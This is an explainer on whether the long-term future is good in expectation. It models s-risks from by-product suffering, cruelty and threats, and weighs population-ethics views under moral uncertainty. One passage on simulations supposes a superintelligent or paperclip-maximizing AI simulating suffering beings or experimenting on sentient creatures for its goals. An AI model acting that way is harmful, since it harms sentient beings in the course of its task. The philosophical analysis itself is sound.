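Moral trade depends on how much people with good values own and how much of it they use for moral ends. An economic argument suggests they will use most of it. The more money people have, the less they gain from spending another dollar on themselves, but another dollar can help strangers almost as much as the one before. Suppose someone values spending c dollars on themselves at ln c and spending d dollars on others at d/10,000,000. They would do best to spend their first $10 million on themselves and the rest on others. Someone with $5 million would give nothing, while someone with $1 billion would give away 99%. Agents who controlled whole galaxies would therefore spend nearly everything on moral aims, even if they were only slightly altruistic.

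The behaviour of today's billionaires doesn't fit this well. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion. With a real return of 5%, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth, but they give about $50 billion, or around 6% of that. Within rich countries, richer people may even give a smaller share than poorer ones.

Some selfish desires also have no limit. A person might value the next thousand years of bliss as much as the last thousand, or want thousands of happy copies of themselves, more shrines in their honour, or more galaxies than a rival has. Unselfish desires can also be limitless and still be misguided. Forethought thinks the argument gives good reason to expect that most resources will go to the desires that are hardest to satisfy, but that these may not be altruistic. As a rough guess, if one person in a thousand is altruistic in the relevant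 way, about one in a hundred people with limitless desires will be.

The future might contain a lot of good even if nobody aimed at it. People have become much richer over the centuries mostly by pursuing their own interests, since trade benefits both sides. Knowledge, complex life and satisfied preferences may also be good in themselves, and agents will produce them for other reasons. Forethought doubts that this would lead to a mostly-great future, though the result could still be very good in absolute terms. This argument is again weakest for beings without power, because self-interested agents might create beings with bad lives if they were useful as servants.

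In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade moved him closer to 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5–10%. These estimates are all positive, but the smaller the mean, the smaller the chance of very bad futures needed to cancel it. Suppose that the futures better than extinction average 7.5% of the best feasible value. A 7% chance of a future as far below zero as the best is above it would then bring the overall mean to zero. If the worst futures were ten times as bad as that, a chance of less than 1% would be enough.

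## How much do the worst futures lower the average?

Very bad futures can cancel out good ones that are much more likely. A small model shows how bad and how likely they would have to be.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that the future can turn out in three ways. With probability p it is one of the best futures, worth +1. With probability q it is one of the worst, worth −k. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The mean is then

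p × 1 + q × (−k) + (1 − p − q) × 0 = p − kq

which is positive only if p exceeds kq. If p = 0.3 and q = 0.02, the mean is 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 when k is 10, and 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 when k is 20. The sign changes at k = p/q = 15.

The table shows how likely the worst futures can be before the mean falls to zero.

| Badness of the worst futures (k) | If the best futures have a 30% chance | If the best futures have a 1% chance |
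|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.001% |

Futures in between matter only if they are worth a sizeable fraction of the best ones. In the example, they have a probability of 68%. If they averaged +0.01 instead of zero, the break-even value of k would rise from 15 to 15.3. If they averaged +0.1, it would rise to 18.4.

A distribution of V can look balanced on a graph and still have a very negative mean if the axis compresses large numbers. OscarD (2024), in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, sketches three possible distributions on such an axis so that astronomically good and bad futures fit on one page. A future worth −10^32 appears only about 7% further from zero than one worth +10^30, although its magnitude is 100 times as large. OscarD has found no particularly strong arguments for any one shape and suspects that people mostly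 choose by intuition.

The size of k depends on three ratios:

k = (resources turned into suffering ÷ resources turned into happiness) × (suffering per unit ÷ happiness per unit) × moral weight of suffering relative to happiness

The first ratio compares one of the worst futures with one of the best. If a bad future turns 1% of its resources into suffering, a good one turns all of its into happiness, and the other two ratios are 1, k is only 0.01. The first two ratios are matters of fact, while the third depends on ethical theory.

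### What counts as an s-risk

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, which excludes factory farming.

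A future can contain astronomical suffering and still be good overall, so the probability of an s-risk is not the same as q. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already has 10^35 happy ones. The event is an s-risk, even though there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) estimates a probability of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate deliberately leaves out happiness, so it isn't the probability that the future is bad.

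### Suffering as a by-product

Baumann calls an s-risk incidental if the suffering is a side effect of an efficient way to achieve something else. Digital workers are one possible source of such suffering. Animals evolved to feel pain, which suggests that negative signals help them learn, so engineers may build learning systems that use such signals too, and complex enough systems of this kind might suffer. Tomasik worries about "suffering subroutines", small parts of a larger program that are similar enough to the pain systems in our brains to feel something.

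Simulations are another possible source of suffering. According to Tomasik, a superintelligent AI might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to learn what aliens are probably like, or simulate battles in detail to prepare for a war. Baumann adds simulations for entertainment. Crowds once watched gladiators fight and criminals die, and violent video games would have victims if their characters could feel. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would need robots to run its mines and factories, and might experiment on sentient creatures.

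This mechanism has better evidence than any of the others because it has already happened on a smaller scale. Natural selection operates regardless of animals' welfare and has produced a great deal of misery, and so have farmers who wanted cheap meat. Tomasik also points out that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that used much more of that energy for computing would probably increase total suffering unless suffering were extremely rare in its computations. But nobody knows whether digital workers would feel anything, and the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that processes that operate regardless of welfare could also create happy minds by accident.

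By-products may be likely, but their k is probably small. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, expects computing hardware built for other tasks to matter orders of magnitude less than hardware built to produce as much pleasure or pain as possible. If optimised hardware produces happiness a thousand times as fast as ordinary computing produces net suffering, a 60% chance of a future full of ordinary computing lowers the mean by only 0.0006. This reduction would be trivial if the best futures had a 30% chance, but it would make the mean negative if their chance were 0.05%.

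Animals could also suffer on a vast scale if people took ecosystems to other planets. Tomasik thinks this may matter less than it seems. Making a planet habitable would take thousands of years, and he expects digital minds, which don't need habitable planets, to arrive much sooner. Baumann is less worried about suffering that arises without powerful agents, since we have seen no sign of life elsewhere.

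### Cruelty

Other s-risks would come from agents who want to cause harm. Some people enjoy hurting others, and future technology could let one person hurt vastly more victims. Sadists are rare, but their effect on the mean depends on how much power they will have. If one person in a thousand would turn everything they controlled into suffering, and everyone had equal power, a thousandth of all resources would go to cruelty in every future. If a single person picked at random ruled everything instead, there would be a one in a thousand chance that all resources went to cruelty, so the expected amount would be the same.

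Concentrated power therefore makes cruelty a larger part of the average only if cruel people are more likely than others to gain power, or if laws and social pressure would otherwise have restrained them. There is reason to fear both. Baumann cites Hitler and Stalin as examples of how much harm people with malevolent traits can do once they rule. If cruel people were ten times as likely as others to gain control, the chance of a wholly cruel future would be 1% instead of 0.1%. With a 30% chance of the best futures, the mean would then be negative only if k were above 30. These figures are illustrative, and we can't infer from a few twentieth-century dictators how often such people would win lasting control of a whole civilisation.

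### Ideology and retribution

Ordinary people can do great harm. Baumann describes how people divide the world into an ingroup and an outgroup, which in extreme cases turns into a desire to hurt the outgroup as much as possible. Many atrocities have targeted people of the "wrong" religion, ethnic group or political ideology. People also want revenge for real or imagined wrongs, and both past and present penal systems have used extraordinarily cruel punishments. War tends to strengthen hatred, cruelty and the wish for revenge.

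History therefore gives much stronger evidence that ideological cruelty will recur than that sadists will rule. It gives little evidence about cruelty on an astronomical scale. Persecutors have usually wanted to expel, subdue or kill people who already existed, which limits the number of victims. Someone would have to create new victims on purpose to fill even one galaxy with suffering. Copying digital minds could make that easy, and a government that believed in endless punishment might want to do it, but no precedent exists for estimating how likely this is.

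### Threats

Agents might also cause suffering that none of them wants for its own sake. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, Alice spends the resources, which he would have used well, on something he thinks is worthless. In both cases, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

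Carrying out a threat uses up resources and gains nothing from a victim who has already refused, so we should expect it to happen mostly when someone misjudges the other side or wants later threats to be believed. But even if it happens rarely, it might do enough harm to cancel out the good a civilisation does. Suppose a civilisation spends a share t of its resources on carrying out threats and the rest on doing good, and each unit spent on threats does k times as much harm as each other unit does good. Its total value is then (1 − t) − kt, which is zero when t = 1/(1 + k). This share is 50% if k is 1, about 9% if k is 10 and about 1% if k is 100.

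Forethought also considers what happens if nobody ever carries out a threat. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of what they own to people with fewer scruples. This would lower p without raising q. Laws might prevent extortion, but Forethought thinks it isn't obvious that groups with opposed values would agree on such laws or that the laws would last.

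There is hardly any evidence on how likely such threats are. People have published little about them, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. Forethought says it has not investigated the issue much, despite its importance, and gives no probability.

Threats also connect the best futures to the worst. A commenter on Shulman's essay observed that a threat to create suffering is useful only if somebody powerful cares about suffering. Rivals therefore have a reason to threaten misery in the same futures in which people create a great deal of happiness. Suppose that altruists are powerful in 40% of futures. Three-quarters of those futures are among the best, and in 5% of those futures someone carries out threats on a huge scale. Then p = 0.3 and q = 0.02, as in the earlier example. If altruists were powerful in 60% of futures instead, p would rise to 0.45 and q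 to 0.03. The break-even value of k would still be 15. With k at 20, giving altruists more power would lower the mean from −0.1 to −0.15.

Another commenter asked whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. Someone who wants a favour from an altruist can offer to create happiness in return, which benefits both sides. If agents mostly bargain this way, having more altruists with power would raise p much more than q.

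### Many unlikely scenarios

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the probability of some s-risk occurring could be non-negligible even if each scenario is highly unlikely. For example, if ten independent scenarios each have a 2% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites psychological research in which people underestimated the probability that at least one of several events would happen, and sometimes judged it lower than the probability of one of those events alone.

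The mean depends on how bad each scenario is as well as how many there are. Ten scenarios with a 2% chance each and a k of 0.01 lower the mean by only 0.002 in total, while a single scenario with a 0.1% chance and a k of 100 lowers it by 0.1. The argument also applies to good futures, which could come about in many ways that nobody has imagined.

The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some prominent effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money) expect a million times as much future happiness as suffering. It considers this far too confident. Suppose someone's reasoning supports that ratio, but they admit a 1% chance that the reasoning is worthless, in which case they would expect the same total, split equally between happiness and suffering. Overall, they should then expect about 99.5% happiness and 0.5% suffering, a ratio of about 199 to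 1. A small chance of an equal split can therefore remove most of an extreme ratio, but it can never bring the ratio below one. That would require a specific reason to expect more suffering than happiness.

Although the Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on s-risks, it thinks it is correct to assume that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, plausibly by quite a lot, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. It adds that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with enormous amounts of it, so the median future is less likely to be positive.

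### Is suffering cheaper to produce than happiness?

Animals seem able to feel more intense pain than pleasure. The usual evolutionary explanation is that one injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than any single success can increase it. One could object that an animal that becomes dominant and has hundreds of offspring gains more than an average animal loses by dying. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* answers that having so many offspring takes many separate successes, and death rules out all the remaining ones.

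Shulman argues that this imbalance needn't hold for minds that somebody designs. He imagines two kinds of computing hardware, "hedonium", which produces as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, and "dolorium", which does the same for pain. H is the pleasure per unit of energy from the first and D is the pain per unit of energy from the second. The net pleasure that a spacefaring civilisation creates is then roughly

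(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

The designer of hedonium can set pleasure to its maximum. Pleasure and pain also make similar demands on memory, reflection and decision-making, so Shulman expects by default that H = D. If so, someone who counts pleasure and pain equally would judge the future good as long as agents make moderately more hedonium than dolorium. Shulman thinks even quite weak benevolence, or some agents' desire for their own pleasure, could be enough.

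The writer Gwern replied that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so we shouldn't expect pleasure to be as easy to produce as pain. Stimulating nerves in the skin is enough to cause terrible pain, but pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman answered that these facts also come from evolution. A burn or a crushed finger is easy to detect at a particular place, so animals evolved direct connections between certain nerves and pain. Things that are good for an animal are harder to detect, so they are less directly connected to pleasure. An artificial mind wouldn't have to copy either arrangement.

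Gwern then pointed out that a mind with preferences and true beliefs about its surroundings can't be satisfied unless those surroundings really are good, and making them good takes effort. This reply works only if a good life requires more than pleasant experience, as people who think value is complex believe.

More basically, nobody has defined the units. Knutsson (2017) compares the question with asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which we can't answer without knowing what one unit of each would be. Researchers could try to count the smallest noticeable differences in pleasure or pain, but it is unclear what this would mean for a fish, let alone for optimised hardware. A machine might register an enormous number of these differences without seeming to suffer much. Knutsson also notes that H and D measure only the energy needed to run the hardware, so dolorium could be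 cheaper to design and build even if H equals D.

The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that Shulman assumes the symmetry without defending it. The Center also expects competition to continue, perhaps among digital minds. If intense suffering motivated animals better than anything else, it may also best motivate their successors, and someone who wanted the most motivated workers might make them feel the most intense pain possible. This doesn't show that D is greater than H, because such workers are not hedonium or dolorium. But if competition leaves few resources for either, the balance of feeling in ordinary working minds will matter much more.

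Those minds might not need pain at all. In standard models of learning from rewards, adding the same amount to every reward in an endless task doesn't change which behaviour is best, so an agent could learn from rewards that were all positive. This doesn't settle whether the agent could feel only different degrees of pleasure, a question Tomasik discusses in *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* and remains very confused about. Even if such minds are possible, he thinks our robot descendants are unlikely to build them out of altruism.

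The available evidence therefore doesn't justify a confident value for D/H, but this uncertainty isn't itself a reason for pessimism. If D/H is equally likely to be 10 or 0.1, its average is 5.05, which would suggest that the same resources produce about five times as much pain as pleasure. But the average of H/D is also 5.05, which would suggest the opposite. The first calculation treats the value of the best future as fixed and the second treats the value of the worst as fixed, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer either. Equal efficiency is a reasonable starting point, though not a well-supported finding.

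### Are the best futures likely enough?

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill accepts that k is greater than one but thinks that p is still greater than kq. Here the best future is one in which agents use most resources to create as much good as they can, and the worst is one in which they use most resources to create as much bad as they can. The comparison only makes sense if "best" and "worst" describe what happens in a future. If "best" meant the 99.99th percentile of the distribution, as in *No Easy Eutopia*, and "worst" meant the 0.01st, the two would be equally likely by definition.

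If H equals D, the reason to put k above one has to come from ethics. In a note to *Better Futures*, a later series of essays, MacAskill (2025) says that in draft work he gives bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness, after allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. With equal resources and equal efficiency, k is then between 4 and 10. If the best futures have a 30% chance, they outweigh the worst only if the worst have a chance below 7.5% when k is 4, or below 3% when k is 10.

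MacAskill relies on the argument from intentions to show that the worst futures are this unlikely. Trish's *Is the future good in expectation?* summarises an interview in which he calls the very best futures somewhat plausible, but not the very worst. The rarity of sadists is good evidence against futures that they would create on purpose. It is weaker evidence against those that result from retribution, which ordinary people often support, and little evidence against those that result from threats. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's guess of a 40 to 1 ratio of helpful to harmful aims is also little evidence against threats, since it concerns what agents want for its own sake and an extortionist may not want anyone to suffer.

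More evidence could strengthen both parts of MacAskill's position. A workable unit of pleasure and pain would help us estimate k, as would a better understanding of how brains produce them. Knowing how often malevolent people gain power, how often extortionists carry out their threats, and whether advanced AI systems can suffer would help us estimate p and q. Researchers can study malevolent people's rise to power in history and perhaps extortion in experiments, but they would still have to extrapolate to agents far more powerful than any that have existed.

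The comparison is less favourable if the best futures are hard to reach, as MacAskill later came to believe. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the essay series, notes that if value is a product of hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only 10^-20 of a near-best one. A future as bad as the best one is good would then outweigh all the rest even with a probability only slightly above 10^-20.

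However, the worst futures might be as hard to reach as the best ones. An agent trying to maximize misery would need to know which minds suffer, what hurts them most and how to produce it efficiently, and could get any of these wrong. If bad futures fall short of the worst by the same proportion as good futures fall short of the best, the expected value keeps its sign. It could turn negative if great good depends on getting many things right but a single mistake is enough to cause great suffering.

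## How far does the answer depend on ethical theory?

Two people can agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about whether the future is good. Suppose a future contains 100 lives, 90 with a welfare of +5 and 10 with a welfare of −20. This future is worth +250 on one theory of value and −200 on another.

Let H be the combined welfare of the good lives, S the combined amount by which the bad lives fall below zero, and N the number of lives. In the example, H = 90 × 5 = 450, S = 10 × 20 = 200 and N = 100. Four kinds of theory fit the formula

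V = gH − rS − cN

where g is the weight of good lives, r is the weight of bad lives, and c is an amount to subtract for every life.

| View | g | r | c | Value of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1 | 1 | 0 | 450 − 200 = +250 |
| Critical-level view, with the level at 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 450 − 200 − 300 = −50 |
| View with a trade-off ratio of 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 450 − 600 = −150 |
| Asymmetric view that gives happy lives no weight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 − 200 = −200 |

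The formula also gives the mean of V if H, S and N stand for the expected amounts across all possible futures. So people who hold these views can disagree about the sign of the mean even if they accept the same probabilities.

### Critical levels

On the total view, adding any life with positive welfare improves the world. Parfit showed that this view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of excellent lives, there is a better and much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living. For example, a billion lives with welfare of +100 are worth less than 101 billion lives with welfare of +1.

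Critical-level views avoid this result. On these views, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some fixed positive level. With the level at 3, the 101 billion lives at +1 are worth −202 billion. But these lives are good for the people living them, and it seems odd to say that their existence makes the world worse. Thornley explains in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* how critical-level views lead to the Sadistic Conclusion, that any population of awful lives is better than some population of good ones. With the level at 3, ten lives at −20 lower the total by 230 and 116 lives at +1 lower it by 232, so it would be better to create the ten miserable people.

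A critical-level view makes a positive mean harder to reach because average welfare must exceed the critical level, not just zero. The average in the example is 2.5, so the future is bad if the critical level is higher than that. The average human life today is about 2.3 points above neutral on the Gallup ladder, if the neutral point is the average of the eight published estimates. A critical level three points above neutral would therefore make humanity's present total negative, and a vast future of modestly good lives would be far worse than extinction.

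Some philosophers replace the single level with a range. If the range runs from 0 to 4, the example is worth +250 at the bottom and −150 at the top, so it is neither better than extinction, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Thornley objects that adding enough lives within the range, such as lives at +2, would stop a wonderful future from being better than extinction or a terrible one from being worse. Adding enough lives with nothing good or bad in them would have the same effect if those lives fall within the range.

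Thornley prefers to say that the exchange rate between goods and bads is imprecise. Suppose no exact amount of happiness is needed to outweigh a unit of suffering, but anything from one to three units could be right. The value of the example then ranges from +250 to −150, so it has no definite sign either.

### How much happiness outweighs suffering?

A trade-off ratio of 3 means it takes three units of happiness to outweigh one equally intense unit of suffering. The good in the example is 450/200 = 2.25 times as large as the bad, so the future is good at any ratio below 2.25 and bad at any ratio above it.

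Rozendal's master's thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (2019), gives an example that supports a ratio above one. Susan lives to 75, and most of her life is pleasant. But in the middle of it a psychopath kidnaps and tortures her for weeks, while she fears it will never end. Some people think it would have been better not to create Susan at all. This intuition may be stronger if one person suffers terribly for a whole life while nineteen others are happy.

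A defender of the total view can reply that the torture may be much more intense than any of Susan's pleasures. Her lifetime total could then be negative even if suffering gets no extra moral weight. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart without an agreed unit for pleasure and pain.

People who think nothing could make up for torture object that giving suffering any finite weight relative to happiness is not enough. A world with millions of tortured people would still be better than a world of perfect happiness if it also contained enough people whose lives were barely good. Counting suffering three times as much as happiness only triples the number of barely good lives required to make up for the torture.

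The answer also depends on whether the ratio applies to whole lives or to moments within them. The table applies it to whole lives, so suffering within a good life gets no extra weight. But suppose each life at +5 contains 15 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If the ratio of 3 applies to each moment, each of these lives counts as 15 − 30 = −15, and all 100 lives in the example are bad. Woodard's *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being* distinguishes two related questions: whether equal amounts of good and bad contribute equally to how well a person's life goes, and whether equal amounts of well-being and ill-being contribute equally to moral value.

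### No credit for happy lives

According to the Asymmetry, we ought to avoid creating people whose lives would be bad, but we have no duty to create people whose lives would be good. Many people find this intuitive. A couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by staying childless, but they would do wrong by knowingly having a child whose life would be nothing but pain.

The asymmetric view in the table turns this into a claim about value by setting g to zero. No future can then score above zero, and extinction guarantees a score of zero. The mean of V therefore can't be positive on this view, however well things are likely to go.

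The view also has the strange consequence that if we can choose whether the next century's people will have lives at +1 or at +100, and different people would exist in each case, both choices are worth zero. A child with a 99.9% chance of a wonderful life and a 0.1% chance of a life at −50 has an expected value of −0.05, so having children would always be bad in expectation. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) reviews the many difficulties of building the Asymmetry into a complete theory that treats uncertainty plausibly. Thomas states the Asymmetry as a claim about what we ought to do, which is easier to defend. Someone could deny any duty to create happy people but still allow their happiness to offset other people's misery.

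Critics also object that it would clearly be better for humanity to survive than to die out. Knutsson replies, following the philosopher Christopher Meacham, that this comparison brings in irrelevant feelings about preserving species, cultures, traditions and knowledge. This reply weakens the objection, but it doesn't explain why a wonderful life should count for no more than a barely good one.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

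Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Trade-off ratios above one and the asymmetric view are examples. On another version, happiness can outweigh mild suffering but not the worst suffering. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a view of this kind from two premises that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
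2. Enough lives that are only just not worth living can outweigh any number of good lives, however good.

Suppose a trillion blissful lives come with a large group of tortured ones. By the second premise, some number of barely bad lives would outweigh the trillion blissful ones. By the first, the tortured group is worse than that number of barely bad lives, so it also outweighs the bliss. The same reasoning works for any number of blissful lives. The argument assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which outcome is better. If we also assume that any two populations are comparable, a single tortured life is enough to outweigh any number of blissful ones.

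Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. Its most serious problem is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since a very large future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. Even if such lives became impossible to compensate for only once there were 10 billion of them, there would be little hope of staying below that number with an expected 10^28 future people. The expected number of tortured lives would be under 10 billion only if each person's chance of having one were below 1 in 10^18.

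Supporters often appeal to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose prosperity depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Some citizens learn of this and walk away. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child, not because her suffering outweighs everyone else's happiness. Leaving doesn't help her, after all. If she lived in a distant country and rescuing her required destroying the city, Mogensen would not react the same way.

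The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on “The weight of suffering”* points out that the child's misery is far from the worst suffering that exists. It also suggests that evolution may have given us an "existence bias" that makes us favour continued existence almost no matter what. If so, our horror at an empty world is weak evidence that such a world would be bad. But suffering-focused intuitions may be unreliable too, because we can imagine one person's agony much more vividly than a trillion happy lives.

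Mogensen's argument also fails if either premise is false. The first is false on the total view, since enough slightly bad lives are together worse than any given amount of torture. The second is false if some goods are too important for any number of trivial bads to outweigh. On one such theory, each life has two scores, the first for deep goods and bads such as autonomy and meaning, and the second for more trivial ones. We total each score separately across a population, compare populations by the first total, and use the second only to break ties.

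This could reverse the verdict on the present world. If 8 billion people have scores of (1, 0) and 10^19 soil arthropods have scores of (0, −1), the total is (8 × 10^9, −10^19), which is better than nothing because the first number is positive. Mogensen suggests that many small wild animals, and perhaps chickens raised for meat, have lives that are at worst only just not worth living. Tortured lives, however, would have negative first scores, so enough of them could still make the total worse than nothing.

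### How high is the bar?

If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, making the future larger without changing its mixture of the two doesn't change whether it is good or bad overall. If nothing can outweigh the worst suffering, a larger future is less likely to be good overall, because each additional person might suffer that badly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that on strongly suffering-focused views, settling space might be undesirable even if the ratio of good to bad were much better than it is today. They conclude that settlement has negative expected value only on relatively strong views of this kind. They think its expected value is positive on a majority of welfarist views, though not an overwhelming one. Counting views doesn't show which are most plausible.

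Defenders of suffering-focused ethics think the burden of proof lies with their opponents. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that even if the best pleasure is as intense as the worst pain, it doesn't follow that one can make up for the other. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) devotes a chapter to the idea that happiness is the absence of suffering, which would leave no positive quantity to weigh against suffering. *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* criticizes that chapter of *What We Owe the Future* for not asking whether any good can outweigh extreme suffering.

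Critics reply that views on which nothing can outweigh torture have absurd implications for decisions about risk. If even one tortured life outweighs any amount of bliss, then reducing the chance of one such life by one in a trillion trillion may be worth giving up happiness for everyone else who will ever live. One could ignore very small probabilities, but would then have to specify a cutoff.

MacAskill takes a middle position with a draft estimate that suffering deserves 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness, but the footnote reporting it doesn't explain how he derived it. With these weights, the example is worth between −350 and −1,550. The mean of V is positive only if expected happiness is more than 4 to 10 times expected suffering. Someone who expects 199 units of happiness per unit of suffering would therefore still think the future good, unlike someone who expects three. The range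 already allows for moral uncertainty, and the result depends heavily on the method used to allow for it.

### One mean from several theories

It is reasonable to be uncertain about these theories. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, describes a series of proofs that each take a list of intuitively compelling conditions and show that no theory can satisfy them all. Any choice of theory therefore seems to require giving up at least one compelling intuition.

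One response is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. Rozendal illustrates the problem using the example of Jenny, who has 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another.

| Option | First theory (51%) | Second theory (49%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 2 |
| B | −100 | 100 | −2 |
| C | 99 | 99 | 99 |

If Jenny followed her favourite theory, she would choose A and accept a 49% chance of doing something terrible. C is almost as good on the first theory and nearly ideal on the second. The usual alternative to following a favourite theory is to compare options by their expected moral value, which is the sum of an option's value on each theory multiplied by one's credence in that theory.

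Suppose someone has 60% credence in the total view and 40% in the asymmetric view. The 100-life future then has an expected moral value of 0.6 × 250 + 0.4 × (−200) = +70. This value would be negative if their credence in the total view fell below about 44%.

This calculation assumes that a unit of value is worth the same on both theories. If a unit on the asymmetric view were worth two on the total view, the sum would be 150 − 160 = −10. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, describe three ways to set the units:

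- **By content.** We find something on which the theories agree and give it the same value on each. The total and asymmetric views could agree on how bad a life at −20 is, which would give the answer of +70.
- **By structure.** We give each theory the same spread of values across the available options. If the only options are this future and extinction, the future is worth +1 on the total view and −1 on the asymmetric view, so the theory with more credence always wins. Adding other options can change the result.
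- **By a universal scale.** Each version of a theory already has its own units, and two versions can differ only in how much they treat as being at stake. We then have to divide our credence among the versions, which still leaves us to decide how likely each scale is.

Rozendal shows that even the first method can be ambiguous. Someone might give equal credence to the total view and a view with a trade-off ratio of 10. Compared with the total view, the second view could give suffering the same weight and happiness a tenth as much, or give happiness the same weight and suffering ten times as much. Both give a ratio of 10, but they lead to different averages.

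| What the two views agree on | Example on the total view | Example with a ratio of 10 | Average | Trade-off ratio after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The badness of suffering | +250 | 45 − 200 = −155 | +47.5 | about 1.8 |
| The goodness of happiness | +250 | 450 − 2,000 = −1,550 | −650 | 5.5 |

The answer changes sign even though the facts, theories and credences are the same. On the first assumption, the averaged ratio cannot exceed 2 when the total view has half of one's credence, even if the other view gives happiness no weight. Rozendal finds this unfair to asymmetric views and thinks the second assumption represents our uncertainty better, but doesn't consider the problem solved. The second ratio, 5.5, happens to fall within MacAskill's range.

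Rozendal also considers setting the units so that each theory's values have the same variance. To do this, we would need to know which futures are possible and how likely each one is. Different probabilities would give the theories different weights, so this method can't avoid uncertainty about the facts either.

### When the stakes decide

An unlikely ethical theory can determine the answer, because expected moral value depends on stakes as well as credences. Greaves and Ord compare the total view with a view on which only people alive now matter. In their example, humanity can expect to last a million years with 7 billion people per century, and everyone alive today could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000.

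The sacrifice gives up as much welfare as 7 million lives contain and saves an expected 700 million future lives. The net benefit on the total view is 99 times the net loss on the other view. If both views give the same value to a present person's welfare, the sacrifice is worthwhile for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the other view. Greaves and Ord show that as the possible future population grows, the total view also outweighs several other theories, including the view that a population's value is its average welfare.

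Critical-level views are an exception, because the stakes they assign also grow with population. Greaves and Ord show that someone with credence in several of these views should act on a single critical-level view, whose level is the average of the others weighted by credence. Someone with equal credence in the total view and a view with a critical level of 3 should act as if the level were 1.5, which makes the 100-life future worth +100. Greaves and Ord expect future people's welfare to exceed a reasonable average of the levels. If welfare fell below that average, the same calculation would count against survival.

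They doubted that any other plausible theory could resist the total view in this way. Rozendal replies that views with a finite trade-off ratio can. On these views, the disvalue of a bad mixture of lives grows without limit as the population grows, just as the value of a good mixture does on the total view. A future with 10^21 lives at +1,000 and half as many at −1,000 is worth +5 × 10^23 on the total view, but −4 × 10^23 on a view that gives happiness a tenth of the weight of suffering.

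Rozendal calls the range of futures on which such views conflict the disagreement zone. With ratios of 1 and 10, it contains every future with between one and ten times as much happiness as suffering. Outside it, both views agree on whether a future is good or bad, so we needn't compare their units. If most plausible ratios of happiness to suffering lie inside the zone, moral uncertainty may matter more than any further evidence about the future. Rozendal thinks our poor grasp of large numbers probably explains any intuition that the method shouldn't apply when theories disagree by such enormous amounts.

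The thesis leaves out views on which no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering, partly because Rozendal finds them implausible. This exclusion matters because if a tortured life counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny credence in that view makes the expected moral value of any future with such a life negative. A theory on which the best lives are infinitely good would have an equally strong effect in the opposite direction, and averaging across the theories can't settle the conflict. Greaves and Ord accept that some results of this kind count against the method. For example, a minute credence that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good shouldn't determine what anyone does, however high the stakes would be if it were true. They think relying on a credence of 1% or more in the total view is more like buying home insurance.

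### Judging by what we would want after reflection

Brauner and Grosse-Holz propose to judge the future by the preferences we would hold after an idealised process of reflection, so that they don't have to choose an ethical theory at the outset. MacAskill suggests a similar standard for people who don't believe in objective moral facts. They can ask whether the future fits the preferences they would have after such a process, instead of whether it is good according to the correct moral view.

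This allows that our present moral views may be mistaken. Most of us disagree with many of our ancestors' moral beliefs and some of our own earlier ones, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz see no reason why moral change should stop now. But we don't know which theory we would accept after reflection, so we still need a probability for each one we might accept and a way to compare their units of value.

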